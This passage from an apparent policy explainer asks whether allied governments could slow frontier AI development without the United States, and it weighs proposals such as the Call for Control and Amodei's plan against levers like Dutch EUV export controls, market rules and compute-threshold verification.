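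American critics of the plan suspect Anthropic of self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the proposed competition exemption a ruse. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that benefits a company can also be good for safety, but the company's interest is a strong reason for a government to set the limits.

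| Proposal | What it seeks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Common standards | 22 signatories at launch; not binding |
| Burnham's G20 pact | Common standards | Four principles, no published text |
| UK-Canada partnership | Common standards and closer work on testing | Renewed in October |
| UK-Norway statement | Shared testing practices; more compute and military AI | Signed in November; not binding |
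| UK-EU digital partnership | Unsettled; may include AI safety | Planned for 2027 |
| Paris declaration | Testing and incident warnings | Pledged in November |
| Amodei's plan | Common standards and a slower pace | Evaluators at work at Anthropic; no law |
| ControlAI's treaty | A halt | No allied government known to support it |

### What could the allies withhold?

America's allies control several things that frontier developers need. The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

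| What they control | Main holder | When withholding it would start to matter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | After a year or more | The machines need American parts |
| Advanced chip manufacture | Taiwan | Within months | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea | Within months | Korea relies on American troops; Micron is an American rival |
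| Data-centre sites | UAE, Norway and others | When developers need new capacity | Developers can build in other countries |
| Large markets | EU, Japan, Britain | When a rule takes effect | Rules affect sales more than training |
| Testing expertise | Britain | With each new model | Testers need the developer's consent |

The countries that could slow frontier AI most quickly have shown the least interest in doing so. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were not among the original signatories of the Call for Control. The Netherlands was an original signatory and already controls ASML's exports of EUV lithography machines. No government has publicly proposed an embargo, but the Dutch export controls show what one would involve.

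The Dutch government could act alone to stop exports of new EUV machines until the main AI developers accepted a limit on training. But it would have to block sales to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Because these are friendly countries, the usual security justification would be weak, and the manufacturer, ASML, might well sue.

An embargo on new ASML machines would work slowly because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have. As an invented example, suppose that chips from a new machine take 15 months to reach data centres, because engineers have to install the machine and factories need months to make and assemble the chips, and that new machines would have raised chip supply by 5 per cent a quarter. If ASML stopped deliveries today, supply would keep growing at that rate for 15 months and then level off. Total supply would be about 4 per cent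 lower over two years than without the embargo, and about 12 per cent lower over three. With any realistic delay, the effect in the first two years is small. Chipmakers would also prioritise their most profitable products, so phone and laptop chips would probably run short before AI chips.

American retaliation could be much quicker. ASML, which had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop the export of an essential part. The United States could also add tariffs, withdraw military support or cut off Dutch users from American models, as it did to foreigners in general within days of a release in June. President Macron called that decision "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, but France had no quick way to reverse it.

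A full trade war with the Netherlands would hurt the United States too, because only a Dutch company makes EUV machines. But the Dutch would suffer within weeks and American developers only after a year or more, so the Dutch government would probably give in first. If the Dutch refused to service installed machines, American developers would feel the effects sooner. But this would also interrupt the supply of chips for cars, phones and hospital equipment around the world, and few coalitions would stay together under that pressure.

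Allies might get more from the US by offering help than by withholding supplies. Each time the US government wants tighter controls on sales of chipmaking tools to China, the Dutch and Japanese governments could ask for something in return, such as access to unreleased models for allied testers or a US law requiring independent evaluation. This would harm them much less than an embargo and would be easier for an American president to accept. It might secure standards, but the US government is unlikely to slow its own developers in exchange for help in staying ahead of China.

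### Can a coalition set terms without the United States?

The main argument for going ahead is that frontier developers want to sell to Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, and a shared standard would cost them less than a different one in each country. Once a developer has tested a model for one large market, it has little reason to skip the test elsewhere. The EU can already go further than the Call for Control, because its AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, argued that a global agreement would take years and that the EU should enforce its existing laws now (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

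The companies would find it awkward to refuse. By June, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, Gizmodo reported, and in September the heads of leading AI firms asked the UN to set controls (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). There is also a diplomatic precedent for acting without the United States, which stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 while the other members adopted a declaration on AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* took this as a sign that other countries will lead when the United States withdraws. However, that declaration was about development and fair access, and it contained few demands on American companies.

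Opponents reply that a coalition without the United States would mostly move AI development elsewhere. Only about 10 per cent of the computing power in the March 2025 count of AI supercomputers was outside the United States and China. If every other country stopped training large models, chip owners there could resell some of their chips to American or Chinese buyers, and Google DeepMind could move work from London to California. Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue, they argue, while frontier AI would advance at nearly the same speed.

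Market rules can affect developers in California but give them little reason to slow training. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the coalition's countries and delays a model there by three months. Even if it earned nothing there during the delay, it would lose about 6 per cent of a year's revenue. In practice it would keep selling the older model and lose less. Avoiding that loss would be a good reason to run a few weeks of tests, but not to give up a generation of models while competitors kept training.

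Whether allied governments need the United States to slow frontier AI depends on their aim. Testing costs a developer little compared with losing a large market, so developers would probably comply with a testing requirement even if the United States didn't impose one. Limiting training would cost a developer far more than losing access to most countries' markets, so developers would move training elsewhere unless the United States imposed the limit too. Even American agreement would not be enough for a halt, because Chinese developers could continue.

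### How could anyone check a slowdown?

Countries would slow down together only if they could tell whether the others were cheating, so they would first have to agree on something to measure. Computing power is the obvious choice, because training a frontier model takes many chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a regime in which developers report very large training runs (above about 10²⁶ operations) and submit them to independent evaluation.

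A run of that size is hard to hide. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 31,000 chips, as many as OpenAI considered for Stargate UK, would need about 93 days to reach the threshold. A developer could try to escape notice by using 3,000 chips, but the run would then take more than two and a half years, so the developer would be slowed down anyway.

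To verify a joint slowdown, inspectors would need to know where the large groups of chips are, what they are being used for and whether several sites are sharing one training run. Sales records and electricity use can help inspectors find a data centre, but don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer can switch between the two. For that, they would need the operator's own records or a tamper-resistant way to log what the chips do. No government has a system like that working across the industry.

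A limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years, well below the threshold. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement would be even harder to check, because someone would have to measure how much of a company's research its AI does.

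Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to a working inspection system, because they can observe training as it happens. Anthropic had begun working with them by November. But thezvi argues that the companies have not given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

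An agreement with China would need much more. The incident hotline helps the two governments warn each other after something has gone wrong, but it does not let either inspect the other's data centres. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites that states have declared, and they can measure how much uranium is there. Inspectors of an AI laboratory would examine software that the developer could copy in minutes. The buildings would also hold commercial and military secrets, so each side would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

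Allies such as Britain, Norway and the UAE could start by requiring operators of data centres on their territory to keep secure records of any very large training run and to let AISI or a similar body examine them. Most of these sites will probably run models that have already been trained, so the records would seldom reveal a frontier training run. But the governments would learn whether this kind of monitoring works and what it costs, and they could offer Washington and Beijing a tested system if either became willing to slow down.
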